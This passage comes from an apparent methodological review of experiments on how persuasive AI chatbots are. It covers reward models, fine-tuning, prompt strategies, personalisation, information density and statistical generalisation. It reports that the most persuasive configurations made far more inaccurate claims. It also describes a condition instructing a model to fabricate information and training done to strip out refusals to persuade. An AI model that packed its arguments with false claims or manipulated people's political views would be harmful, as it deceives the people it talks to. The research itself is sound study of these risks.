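Hackenburg and colleagues call the gain on the small Llama model "likely a lower bound" on what reward models can do, because all the candidates for a given reply came from the same prompt. In a conversation assigned to storytelling, for example, the reward model chose among 12 replies written under the storytelling instructions and could never pick one that led with statistics. This let the researchers separate the reward model's contribution from the prompt's, but it also removed much of the variety that the reward model could have used.

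The argument is sound, but nobody has shown how much choosing across prompts would add. The researchers also never used the scores to retrain the persuading model. Reward models are usually used for that purpose in *reinforcement learning*, where a model attempts a task repeatedly and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports large gains in persuasion from reinforcement learning, along with many more fabricated claims, but the listeners were language models rather than people.

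A reward model learns to predict the outcome its makers measured, which in this case was change in stated opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found almost no correlation (0.05) between their effects on support for a petition and their effects on signing it. With only 15 data points, the comparison could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a reward model trained on opinions might not increase the number of signatures, and a campaign that wanted signatures would do better to train on signatures.

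### A second experiment on training

A 2026 experiment seems at first to contradict the Llama results. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, recruited 835 American adults on Prolific. The participants read a short text on each of ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and whether to keep the penny, and rated their agreement before and after each one. Nobody had a conversation with a model. Each participant's texts all came from one of five sources:

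- neutral texts, the same for everyone;
- Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on web pages promoting conspiracy theories;
- that model after further fine-tuning on persuasive arguments;
- that model again after a stage of *preference optimisation*;
- GPT-4, with a prompt to persuade.

All the model-written texts used the reader's personal details.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of arguments for the same claim, of which one moved people more than the other. Let h be how much more the model has come to favour the better argument, compared with the model before this stage. The version used here, Identity Preference Optimization, minimises the average of

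**(h − 1/(2τ))²**

where h is measured in logarithms of probability and τ is a setting that limits how far the model may drift. Training thus pushes the model towards the better argument by a fixed margin and no further.

Dalmiere and colleagues report results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased opinion change by 0.30 compared with the conspiracy-trained model. Preference optimisation added almost nothing (0.03). GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral ones (−0.01).

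Fine-tuning worked here and failed in the 19-model study, but the two experiments measured it against different baselines. Hackenburg and colleagues started from a model with ordinary chat training that could already hold a sensible conversation, while Dalmiere and colleagues started from one they had just trained to write like a conspiracy website. Some of the improvement may have come from undoing that training, but we can't tell how much because no group read texts from an ordinary Llama model. The training examples also differed, since one team used whole dialogues and the other used written arguments.

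The preference-optimisation result doesn't contradict the reward-model result. Both methods learn from what moved people, but preference optimisation changes the model that writes the text, while the reward model chooses between finished replies. The preference pairs also came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning examples, so there may have been little left to learn from them. The experiment could easily have missed a real gain. A rough calculation from the published averages gives an interval for d from about −0.2 to 0.2, and the upper end is more than half the size of the fine-tuning effect. Dalmiere and colleagues note that failing to find a difference doesn't establish that the methods are equal.

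The training may not have made the model as persuasive as it could have been. Dalmiere and colleagues tried several training settings at each stage and chose between them based on whether another language model classified the output as coherent or gibberish, not on how persuasive it was.

The GPT-4 result is the hardest to believe. In the earlier static-message experiment, texts by a model of average size clearly persuaded American readers, and GPT-4 Turbo was among the frontier models tested. The paper's supplementary regression also puts GPT-4 well above the neutral text for readers with a typical starting opinion, although the raw averages are almost identical. The study wasn't preregistered, which the researchers attribute to an oversight. The study is reasonable evidence that training on persuasive arguments can improve a small model, but weak evidence that preference optimisation can't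 help or that GPT-4 doesn't persuade.

### Computation at the time of reply

Choosing between candidate replies is the only form of extra computation at reply time that researchers have clearly tested on people. The experiments compared a single reply with one chosen from 12 or 20 candidates. The number of candidates varied only between studies, which also used different models, so the experiments don't show how persuasive a reply chosen from 5 or 100 would be.

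The length and speed of replies also matter. In their contest between AI and debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI in some conversations to the debaters' reply length and speed. Normally the AI averaged 294 words per reply and began answering in under a second. In the limited version it averaged 51 words and took about 92 seconds. This cut its effect by 4.2pp (interval 2.8 to 5.5) and made it about as persuasive as debaters who had practised against the AI. The loss is larger than any gain from a reward model in the 19-model study, although the models and issues differ.

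The experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't show which limit reduced persuasion. This matters for *reasoning models*, which generate a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. The extra thinking might produce better arguments, but the participant has to wait for them. If waiting alone makes people harder to persuade, some of the benefit would be lost.

No published experiment on human listeners appears to have compared the same model with more and less reasoning, or with and without web search. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) comes closest for reasoning. It compared o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, with human persuaders in a game where people chose between policies according to values the researchers had assigned to them. The analysis kept 184 of 413 rounds, mainly because listeners in many of the others hadn't started with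 the choice that best fitted those values. A comparison between o3 and people can't show what the reasoning contributed, and the listeners weren't defending their own opinions.

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) isolates reasoning by using models whose "thinking" mode can be switched on and off, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B, but the listeners were other language models. In one task, the persuader had to convince a model of a wrong answer on a multiple-choice exam. The same switch would make an experiment on people fairly simple, because researchers could use one model and one prompt and randomly assign participants to either mode. Without such an experiment, researchers can't attribute recent models' higher scores to reasoning, because these models also differ from older ones in size and post-training.

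The effect of web search is just as uncertain. Search could give a model fresher and more specific evidence, which ought to help if facts persuade people, but it could also stop the model from inventing convenient statistics. The 19-model study used a model with web search to check the claims afterwards, but didn't test whether search helped the persuaders.

### Refusals and weak elicitation

Developers train many models to decline some requests, which can include requests to persuade. If a model refuses to argue in some conversations, those participants still count in the treated group, which lowers the average effect. Suppose a model shifts participants' views by 10 points when it cooperates, but refuses in 30% of conversations and has no effect in those. The measured effect is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. That figure is correct for ordinary users of the product, but too low for someone who can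 remove the safeguards or who has an equally capable model without them.

Excluding refusals from the analysis can bias the result, just as dropouts can, because a model may refuse more often on certain issues or with certain people. It is better to report the refusal rate alongside the effect for all participants.

Refusals affected both training experiments. Dalmiere and colleagues started from a version of Llama that its publisher had already altered to refuse less, but it still refused when instructed to be more persuasive. They trained it on conspiracy material partly to overcome this. Testing the model before that training would have shown an effect near zero because of its refusals, which would not have measured its ability to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues removed refusals from the ordinary conversations they used to train their open models. The commercial models in the same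 study kept their developers' safeguards, so differences between the open and commercial models may also partly reflect how often each refused.

A model that cooperates fully can also persuade less than it is able to if the method suits it badly. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's model moved opinion by 0.40 scale points with a plain request to persuade but by only 0.25 with an information prompt, while Claude moved it by 0.26 and 0.39 respectively. Because the information prompt had succeeded before, a careful team might well have used it for every model, and would then have understated the persuasiveness of OpenAI's model by more than a third.

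## Prompts, strategies and conversation format

The prompt is the easiest part of a configuration to vary and also the easiest to leave out of a summary. In the 19-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each persuasive conversation. Six each described one strategy from research on political persuasion. A "mega" prompt described all six strategies and let the model choose among them, and a plain prompt contained only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

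The table compares each prompt with the plain one. The last column gives the lowest and highest results across four sets of conversations, two from the first study and one from each of the others.

| Prompt | Main instruction | Difference from plain prompt (pp) | Lowest and highest (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present plenty of facts and evidence | +2.29 | +1.41, +2.81 |
| Mega | Use any or none of the six strategies | +1.37 | +0.86, +1.87 |
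| Debate | Use rhetorical devices from UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 | +0.72, +1.97 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91, +0.54 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 | −0.80, +0.75 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's own moral values | −0.78 | −1.82, −0.25 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47, −0.68 |

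The models moved opinion by 10.60 percentage points with the information prompt, 27% more than the 8.34 points with the plain prompt. Even the least effective prompts persuaded people. Deep canvassing did about 1.5 points worse than the plain prompt, so it must still have moved opinion by nearly 7 points.

The order of the prompts was fairly consistent. The information prompt ranked first in three of the four sets. In the other, which used mostly open models, the debate prompt was half a point ahead, which could easily be chance. The size of the differences was much less consistent. The gap between the best and worst prompts was about 3 points in the first three sets but 6.3 points in the last, which used only recent commercial models. A 6.3-point gap is about twice the gain the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in compute.

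### A strategy and how well a model carries it out

The study had no human persuaders, so the table shows how well these models persuade when told to use a strategy. That isn't enough to conclude that facts generally persuade people while listening to them or appealing to their values doesn't. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point, and add that psychological strategies may be at a particular disadvantage when an AI uses them, for example if people see it as less empathic.

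The researchers checked whether the models followed their instructions by having GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations for how much of each strategy they contained. Under every prompt, the requested strategy had the highest average score. No human graders confirmed these scores, and the researchers warn that using one AI to judge another risks circularity. The scores also don't measure how well a model used a strategy, so a dull, obviously invented anecdote about a nurse would count as storytelling just as a moving one would.

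Some strategies also suit a chatbot badly. The storytelling prompt asks for personal experiences, which a language model doesn't have, so it must invent them or borrow someone else's. Deep canvassing comes from door-to-door campaigning, where a canvasser listens at length before making a case. Conversations in this study were short, so a model that used its first few turns to ask questions had less time left to argue. This would be much less of a problem for a canvasser on a doorstep, but nobody has tested whether it explains deep canvassing's poor result.

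To compare the strategies themselves, researchers would need people and models to use each one in the same kind of chat. If deep canvassing were the least persuasive for both, that would be evidence against the strategy in typed conversation. If it were the least persuasive only for models, the problem would be how the models use it or how people respond to a machine using it.

### The best prompt depends on the model

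The information prompt helped some models much more than others. The table shows the third study's four models. Each cell gives the average under the other seven prompts, followed by the figure under the information prompt. (About half of these conversations also used a reward model to choose the replies.)

| Model | Persuasive effect (pp) | Fact-checkable claims per conversation | Share of claims rated accurate |
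|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.5 → 10.4 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% |

The newer GPT-4o beat GPT-4.5 by 1.3 points under the other prompts, but the two were level under the information prompt. Whether a researcher reports a tie for first place or a clear winner therefore depends on which prompts they test.

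The evidence that the models respond differently to the information prompt is very strong for the number of claims but more mixed for persuasion. The prompt added about 18 claims to the newer GPT-4o's conversations and only 8 to the older one's. GPT-4.5's persuasion gain from the prompt was 3.15 points larger than the older GPT-4o's (95% interval 1.35 to 4.94), and the newer GPT-4o's was 1.71 points larger (−0.04 to 3.47). The paper's methods section describes both results as statistically significant, but the second just misses the usual threshold (p = 0.056). The difference of about 1.5 points between the gains of GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o could also be due to chance.

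The experiment by Chen and colleagues showed the same pattern more strongly: the information prompt helped Claude but hurt OpenAI's model. Given these two experiments, we can't safely assume that the information prompt will be the best prompt for a model it hasn't been tested on.

The differences look larger still in an experiment where language models simulated the listeners. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models argue for false statements, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris, when he worked in Munich. An attempt succeeded if the listener gave the false answer after reading the persuader's message. They tried 11 psychological strategies on 1,919 facts. The table shows how four of these strategies changed the success rate, in percentage points, compared with giving the persuader no strategy.

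| Strategy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Falcon-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | +12.7 | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| Repetition | −3.0 | +10.9 | +5.0 |
| Authority | +4.0 | −2.3 | −6.6 |
| Fluency | +11.8 | +8.9 | +8.0 |

Scarcity was the best strategy for Llama but had almost no effect for the other two models. Repetition was the best for Qwen but slightly harmful for Llama. A few strategies had consistent effects across models. Fluency, which means making a claim easy to take in, helped all three models and GPT-4o, while flattery lowered the success rate of all four.

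This is weaker evidence about persuaders than it looks, because each model in this test argued with a copy of itself, so changing the model also changed the listener. Llama may be especially easy to sway with scarcity rather than especially good at using it. An earlier round, in which every model argued with every other and chose its own approach, suggests that the listener matters a good deal. Falcon was the best persuader when the listener was Falcon or Qwen, while Qwen was the best when the listener was GPT-4o or Llama. Accepting a wrong answer about a poet is also very different from changing one's mind about taxes. Ju and colleagues therefore give a good reason to test strategies on several models, but their rankings shouldn't be used to predict which strategies will persuade people.

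### Conversations and static messages

Researchers also choose the format of the exchange. In their first and third studies, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a persuasive message of about 200 words instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 percentage points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved opinion by 2.94 and 3.60 points more than the messages did.

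The paper reports these gains as 41% and 52%. The published numbers match the 52%, but they give 48% for the first gain (2.94 on a base of 6.1), so the 41% presumably uses a different base. Either way, the conversations were clearly more persuasive when people answered straight afterwards.

A month later, conversation's advantage over the static message had almost disappeared. Among people who answered again, the effect of the GPT-4o conversation had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 points, and that of the static message from 6.1 to 3.0. The margins of error are wide enough that conversation could still have been ahead by a point or two. But a campaign choosing a format a month before an election has much less reason to prefer conversation than the immediate results suggest.

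*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) found no such advantage for conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this earlier work as smaller in scale, and one possible explanation is that its sample was too small to detect an advantage. In their third study, opinions after the treatment had a standard deviation of about 14 points after adjusting for starting opinions (a rough figure estimated from the published margins). With that much variation, an experiment needs nearly 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 3.3 points, and four times as many if the true advantage is half as large.

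Both results could also be correct, because "conversation" covers very different things. In the third study, conversations under the deep-canvassing prompt scored 3.3 points below the average for all prompts. If GPT-4.5 lost the same amount, its effect would fall from 10.5 to about 7.2 points, barely more than the 6.9 for its static message. Under the information prompt, its effect was 15.5 points, more than twice that of the static message. A study of the same model might well find little or no advantage for conversation if the chatbot mainly asked questions and listened, but a very large one if it mainly gave information.

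The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of talking back and forth. People can read 200 words in about a minute, while the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and gave the model several chances to add new arguments. In the first study, the static messages came from a prompt with no particular strategy. Nobody in this experiment read a long static text full of facts. Such a text might have done as well as a conversation, or it might have bored people into skipping it. In the later contest with debaters, an AI limited to human length and speed lost much of its effect, which also suggests that the amount of text matters.

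This makes it hard to apply a result from one format to the other. For instance, the static-message experiment on model size didn't measure how much size matters in a conversation, and a 3-point advantage for conversation applies to the particular mixture of prompts these researchers used.

### Personalisation

Many people worry that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

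- adding the participant's first answer, and their written explanation of it, to the prompt;
- fine-tuning the model on conversations that included such details along with nine others, among them age, gender, education and party;
- giving the same details to the reward model that chose between replies.

Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average, about 5% of the 8.5-point effect without it. No single method in any of the studies added more than one point.

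The result is precise enough to rule out a large average gain from these methods with this kind of information and conversation, but it doesn't show that tailoring hardly matters.

The models without personal details could still tailor their arguments to what the participant typed. Someone who wrote "I'm a nurse and I can't afford my rent" would probably get a reply about nurses and rent. The 0.43 measures the value of knowing some facts before the conversation starts. Personal details could matter more in a static message, where the model has no other way of learning about the reader, although Hackenburg and Margetts found no clear gain there either.

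An average can also hide variation between people. If personalisation added 4 points for one person in ten and nothing for everyone else, the average gain would be 0.4. Hackenburg and colleagues instead take their small gain as support for theories in which people differ little in how they respond to a given message. They reason that tailoring can only help if different people need different messages, so a small gain suggests small differences. That inference is fair only if the models were good at matching messages to people, because poor matching would keep the gain small however much people differed.

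The average includes some methods that seem to have had no effect and others that may have had a larger one. Adding personal details made almost no difference to the fine-tuned Llama models (+0.02) but helped more when a reward model chose the replies (+0.89, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.77). With so many comparisons, some of this variation is certainly noise. Still, someone who wanted to personalise would use the best method available, and might have much better data than the experiment used, such as months of a person's previous conversations with an assistant.

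### Combining everything

The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and personalisation moved opinion by 15.9pp, compared with 9.4pp for the average condition. To find them, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a *random forest*, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict opinion change in each condition, and took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Each prediction came from a forest trained on other conversations, which matters because picking the 500 people who had moved furthest would mostly have selected people with unusual answers.

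Among people who initially disagreed with the stance, these conversations had an effect of 26.1pp, compared with 15.2pp for the average condition. The paper doesn't give a margin of error for the 15.9, but with 500 conversations it is probably a little over a point either way.

Most of the effect seems to come from the model and the prompt, although the researchers describe this as pulling all the levers at once, which suggests that the gains build on each other. GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o reached 15.5 and 15.4 points with the information prompt alone, averaged over conversations with and without personalisation and with and without the reward model. Choosing the best of the remaining settings added half a point at most, which is within the margin of error. So anyone with a good commercial model and one well-chosen prompt could have come close to the maximum in this study without special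 training.

### Information density as an explanation

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that conversations persuade more when the AI packs them with information. They measured this as *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation, as counted by GPT-4o. Results for eight prompts and 19 models can't by themselves predict how a new prompt or model would perform. But if Hackenburg and colleagues are right, it should be possible to estimate a new configuration's persuasiveness by counting its claims, before anyone has tested it on people.

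They offer two main pieces of evidence. Prompts that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion, at the rate of 0.30pp per extra claim mentioned earlier (interval 0.23 to 0.38). They also estimated how much of the difference between conditions the number of claims could account for. In outline, the calculation compares three statistical models of people's final opinions:

**share explained = (R²(claims) − R²(baseline)) / (R²(full) − R²(baseline))**

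R² is the proportion of the variation in final opinions that a statistical model accounts for. The baseline model uses only starting opinions and which study each participant was in. The second model adds the number of claims expected in each condition, and the full model also adds the best available prediction of each condition's opinion change. The share is the second model's gain in R² over the baseline, divided by the full model's gain. With invented R² values of 0.600, 0.611 and 0.625, the share would be 0.011 / 0.025, or 44%. The real share was also 44% across all conditions, and 75% among the developers' models.

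These percentages describe differences between conditions. Most of the variation in whether individual people change their minds has nothing to do with the condition, so the 44% figure for claims doesn't apply to that variation.

The 15.9-point estimate can be used to check how much of the gain in persuasion the number of claims accounts for. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation in the most persuasive conditions, 16.9 more than the average of 5.6. At 0.30 points per claim, the predicted gain is about 5.1 points, nearly four-fifths of the actual gain of 6.5. The predicted gain ranges from 3.9 to 6.4 points across the interval for the rate.

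That is encouraging, but the rate and the gain come from the same experiments, so the check mainly shows that the numbers are consistent with each other. The explanation fits individual models less well. This table applies the same rate to the information prompt in the third study.

| Model | Extra claims | Predicted gain (pp) | Actual gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 14.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 7.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
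| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 18.4 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Grok-3 | 22.2 | 6.7 | 2.8 |

The prediction is good for GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o, too high for the newer GPT-4o, and more than double the observed value for Grok-3. Grok-3 made more claims than any other model in the third study but was less persuasive than two of them. Perhaps extra claims matter less after the first twenty or so, or perhaps Grok-3's were less relevant or less believable. The norms prompt doesn't fit well either. In the third study it led to about 12 claims per conversation, compared with 4 for the plain prompt, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive. Claims like "most people in your area agree" may be checkable but give people little reason to change their minds.

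The bigger limitation is that the researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for facts probably also changes the length, structure and confidence of the replies, among other things, and any of these could make the replies more persuasive. The researchers also used only eight prompts, though across tens of thousands of conversations. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be nearly perfect or very weak.

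Participants' own impressions provide some support. After the conversation they rated how much they felt they had learned, and prompts with higher ratings also tended to be more persuasive (a correlation of 0.90, interval 0.55 to 1.00). This measure doesn't rely on GPT-4o to count claims, but people may say they learned a lot because they changed their minds.

A direct test would keep the model, strategy and length of the replies the same and randomly assign the number of claims, say five, ten or twenty. Until someone runs it, information density is a reasonable guide to which prompts to try first, but it isn't reliable enough to replace a test on people, especially for a new model. Hackenburg and colleagues are more confident that the mechanism will hold for other models and issues, because research on human persuaders also finds that information changes minds. That research makes it likely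 that information will help in general, but it provides little evidence of how much each additional claim adds when a chatbot makes thirty of them.

### The loss of accuracy

When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim from 0 to 100, and counted anything above 50 as accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate by this measure. The information prompt lowered that share for every model in the third study, by 5 percentage points for the older GPT-4o and by 28 for Grok-3, which then got more than half its claims wrong. In the most persuasive conditions, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Given the number of claims made, that is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

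The automated ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (correlation of 0.84). But the fact-checkers saw only 198 messages, all from the older GPT-4o, which was the most accurate model in the third study. It is less certain how well the ratings work for a model like Grok-3, which makes far more claims and more dubious ones.

The researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, to test whether false claims persuade people or just appear when a model tries to say a lot. The model was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, and possibly less (−0.73 percentage points, interval −1.74 to 0.28). But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the result is weak evidence of how persuasive a model that lied freely could be.

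Comparing across conditions is more informative. In the third study, among conditions with the same total number of claims, persuasion was 0.30 points lower for each additional inaccurate claim. An extra claim of any kind went with a gain of 0.31 points, so an extra inaccurate claim went with almost no gain. This is only a correlation, and it could arise because the models that make things up also argue badly in other ways, but it fits the idea that the falsehoods are a by-product.

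More persuasive models aren't always less accurate. Among the open models with uniform post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, with the share of accurate claims rising by about 5 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy when the researchers changed the prompt or added the reward model, and between the two releases of GPT-4o. Even in these cases, the loss of accuracy varied. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 14.7pp in the second study, when 56% of its claims were accurate, and by 15.5pp in the third, when 72% were.

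## Drawing general conclusions from a few models, prompts and issues

Adding participants makes an estimate more precise only for the models, prompts and issues in the experiment. A claim about AI in general is also uncertain because other models, prompts or issues might have given a different result, and the usual margin of error doesn't include that uncertainty.

### The variance of an average effect

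Imagine that researchers draw M models, P prompts and I issues at random from large populations, test them in every combination, and spread N people evenly across them. The variance of the average effect (the square of its standard error) is then roughly

**variance = σ²(model) / M + σ²(prompt) / P + σ²(issue) / I + σ²(person) / N**

The first three σ² terms measure how much the true effect varies between models, between prompts and between issues. The last covers differences between individual people. N appears only in the last term, so adding participants does not change the other three.

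The third study in the 19-model experiment gives rough values for most of these. The standard deviation is about 1.4 points between its four models and about 2.0 points between its eight prompts. For individual opinions, it is about 14 points, as estimated earlier. If half the participants are in the control group, σ²(person) is 4 × 14², or 784. For issues, this calculation uses an invented standard deviation of 3 points.

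| Models | Prompts | Issues | People | Model term | Prompt term | Issue term | Person term | Standard error (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 2.63 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 1.21 |

Increasing the number of people from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changes the standard error. Using ten models, ten prompts and 100 issues cuts it by more than half, even with only 1,000 people. The usual calculation includes only the variation between people, so with one model and 100,000 people it gives a standard error of 0.09 points, which is about 30 times too small for a claim about models and prompts in general.

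The formula leaves out interactions, such as the information prompt helping some models more than others, which add further variance. But the issue term may be smaller than in the table. Among people who answered again a month later, GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.8 points on ten issues and by 9.0 points on the much larger set that Hackenburg and colleagues used next. That is reassuring, although a single close match could be luck.

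### The fixed-effect fallacy

A statistical analysis can treat the tested models as a *fixed effect*, where the conclusion covers only those models, or as a *random effect*, where they are a sample from a larger population. A fixed effect is fine for someone who only wants to know about GPT-4o, but it is a mistake to use one and then make a claim about models in general.

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in experiments on words in 1973 and called it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A researcher who wants to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs might show twenty of each to fifty people. If they recognise the nouns faster, it may be because these particular nouns are short or familiar. Testing 5,000 people wouldn't help, since they would all see the same forty words.

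Clark suggested combining two tests. One gives a statistic F₁, which treats people as the sample, and the other gives F₂, which treats words as the sample. In both cases a larger value is stronger evidence of a difference. The combined statistic is

**min F′ = F₁ × F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)**

If F₁ is 20 and F₂ is 5, min F′ is 4. If F₁ rises to 200 and F₂ stays the same, min F′ rises only to 4.9. Min F′ cannot exceed F₂, so strong evidence across people can't make up for weak evidence across words.

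Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that, in extreme cases, either test on its own gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. A test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would then give them at least half the time. But min F′ was very conservative when words differed little, so it could miss real effects.

Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) later argued, in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, that psychologists had taken Clark's advice too far and that much of the practice rested on misconceptions. Matching the words carefully, or showing the same words in every condition, removes much of the bias that concerned Clark. AI experiments can do something similar by having every model argue about the same issues, so that an easy issue raises every model's score. This makes the comparison fair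 on those issues, but a model that happens to be good on them could still lose on others.

Jackson and Jacobs applied the argument to persuasion research in 1983. To test whether frightening messages persuade better than calm ones, an experimenter might write one of each. But the two messages will also differ in many other ways, any of which could explain the result. Jackson and Jacobs therefore recommended using several messages of each kind and treating them as a sample in the analysis. An experiment that uses only GPT-4 to represent "AI" has the same problem as one that uses a single frightening message to represent all frightening messages.

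Repeating an experiment with the same materials doesn't show whether its results generalise to others. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology*, a history of two crises in social psychology, quotes the psychologist Epstein's view that even replicable results are unlikely to hold across "minor variations in stimulus conditions". For example, the older release of GPT-4o gave steady results, but they didn't carry over to the newer one.

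### Yarkoni and his critics

In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extended the criticism to most of psychology. He argues that a hypothesis stated in words and its statistical test should refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, and that in psychology they usually don't. Psychologists often use *linear mixed models*, which can include several random effects at once. He says they routinely include one for people but rarely for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly want to generalise over those too. On this view, a test of "AI persuades people" would need random effects for models, prompts and issues.

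*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 38 commentaries on the article. One of them, *The stimulus-response crisis* (Wilford, Baggs and colleagues, 2022), agrees that psychologists fail to account for variation within experiments, but blames the habit of presenting a stimulus and recording a response. It recommends perturbation experiments, in which researchers disturb an ongoing activity and watch how it changes. A persuasion researcher could, for example, change the AI's strategy halfway through a conversation. That might reveal more about how persuasion works, but the conversation would still involve a particular model, so the researcher would need to try others.

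Other commentators argued that random effects wouldn't solve the problem, or that observing an effect in many contexts wouldn't add up to a general theory. The first objection is serious for AI persuasion, because a random effect assumes that the tested items are roughly a random sample, and nobody can draw a random sample of all possible prompts. A claim about prompts in general is therefore less certain than the formula implies, but that is little reason to go back to treating eight prompts as the only ones.

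The second point favours explanations over sampling. If researchers knew why a chatbot persuades, they could predict the effect of one they hadn't tested. Hackenburg and colleagues hope that information density will make such predictions possible, but it predicts Grok-3's results badly, so sampling is still necessary for now.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite Yarkoni themselves. Their participants weren't representative of the UK, but they point out that generalising also depends on the samples of issues and models, and that theirs are "unusually large and diverse". This is clearly true of the issues but less convincing for the models, since nine of the 19 are versions of Qwen1.5.

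The results for prompts show how much the choice between fixed and random effects can matter. Each prompt's overall effect is an average over four sets of conversations, with more weight on the more precise estimates. This treats the four sets as fixed, so the standard error leaves out variation between them. Deep canvassing comes out 1.53 points worse than the plain prompt, with a standard error of 0.22. But its four estimates were −1.51, −0.68, −0.69 and −3.47, which differ far more than their individual standard errors of 0.4 to 0.5 would suggest.

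Treating the four sets as a sample gives an average of −1.6 with a standard error of 0.66, three times the published one, and a 95% interval from −3.7 to +0.5. All four estimates are negative, so deep canvassing is probably worse in general, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error suggests. For the information prompt, the same calculation raises the standard error only from 0.23 to 0.32, and the 95% interval, from 1.2 to 3.2, stays well above zero.

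### Predicting a fifth model

The third study's four models, whose design and versions an earlier section described, moved opinion by 11.76, 10.51, 9.05 and 8.62 points. Their mean is 9.99 and their standard deviation, s, is 1.43. A *prediction interval* uses these figures to estimate where the next model's result should fall:

**prediction interval = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/M)**

The 1 under the square root allows for the new model's distance from the average, and the 1/M allows for error in the average. For a 95% interval, the multiplier t is 3.18 with four models and about 1.96 with a very large number of models. The interval is therefore 9.99 ± 3.18 × 1.43 × 1.12, or 4.9 to 15.1.

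The same four results support much narrower intervals for narrower claims. (The first row is a rough calculation from the published standard errors.)

| Claim | 95% interval (pp) |
|---|---|
| The average effect of these four models on people like the participants | 9.3 to 10.7 |
| The average effect of all models like these | 7.7 to 12.3 |
| The effect of one new model like these | 4.9 to 15.1 |

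A paper that reports the first interval and then discusses "frontier AI" makes its evidence look several times more precise than it is. But the third interval has problems too.

Sampling error in the four results makes the models look slightly more different than they are. The standard errors are between 0.41 and 0.58, and removing their contribution narrows the interval to about 5 to 15.

More seriously, two of the four models are versions of GPT-4o, so the sample may be closer to three models than four. Dropping the older version widens the interval to 3.7 to 17.2. Averaging the two versions instead narrows it to 6.1 to 13.7, because the average hides the 3-point gap between them. OpenAI also made three of the four models, so the sample provides little evidence of how much results vary between developers.

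Four results are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If models' effects follow a bell curve, which four results can't confirm, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.8 to 5.3 points. The large value of t allows for this uncertainty and is the main reason the interval is so wide.

The assumption that the four models are a random sample is the hardest to defend. Hackenburg and colleagues chose them because they were prominent and available in spring 2025. The three other commercially post-trained models from the earlier studies scored between 7.7 and 8.7, well inside the interval, but the three smallest open models scored between 1.2 and 3.1, well below it. So the interval might be reasonable for another commercial model of that period, but not for language models in general. If newer models are generally more persuasive, it will also be too low for them.

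It also applies only to the average over the prompts in the study. With the information prompt alone, GPT-4.5 reached 15.5 points, above the interval's upper end.

### A meta-analysis of seven studies

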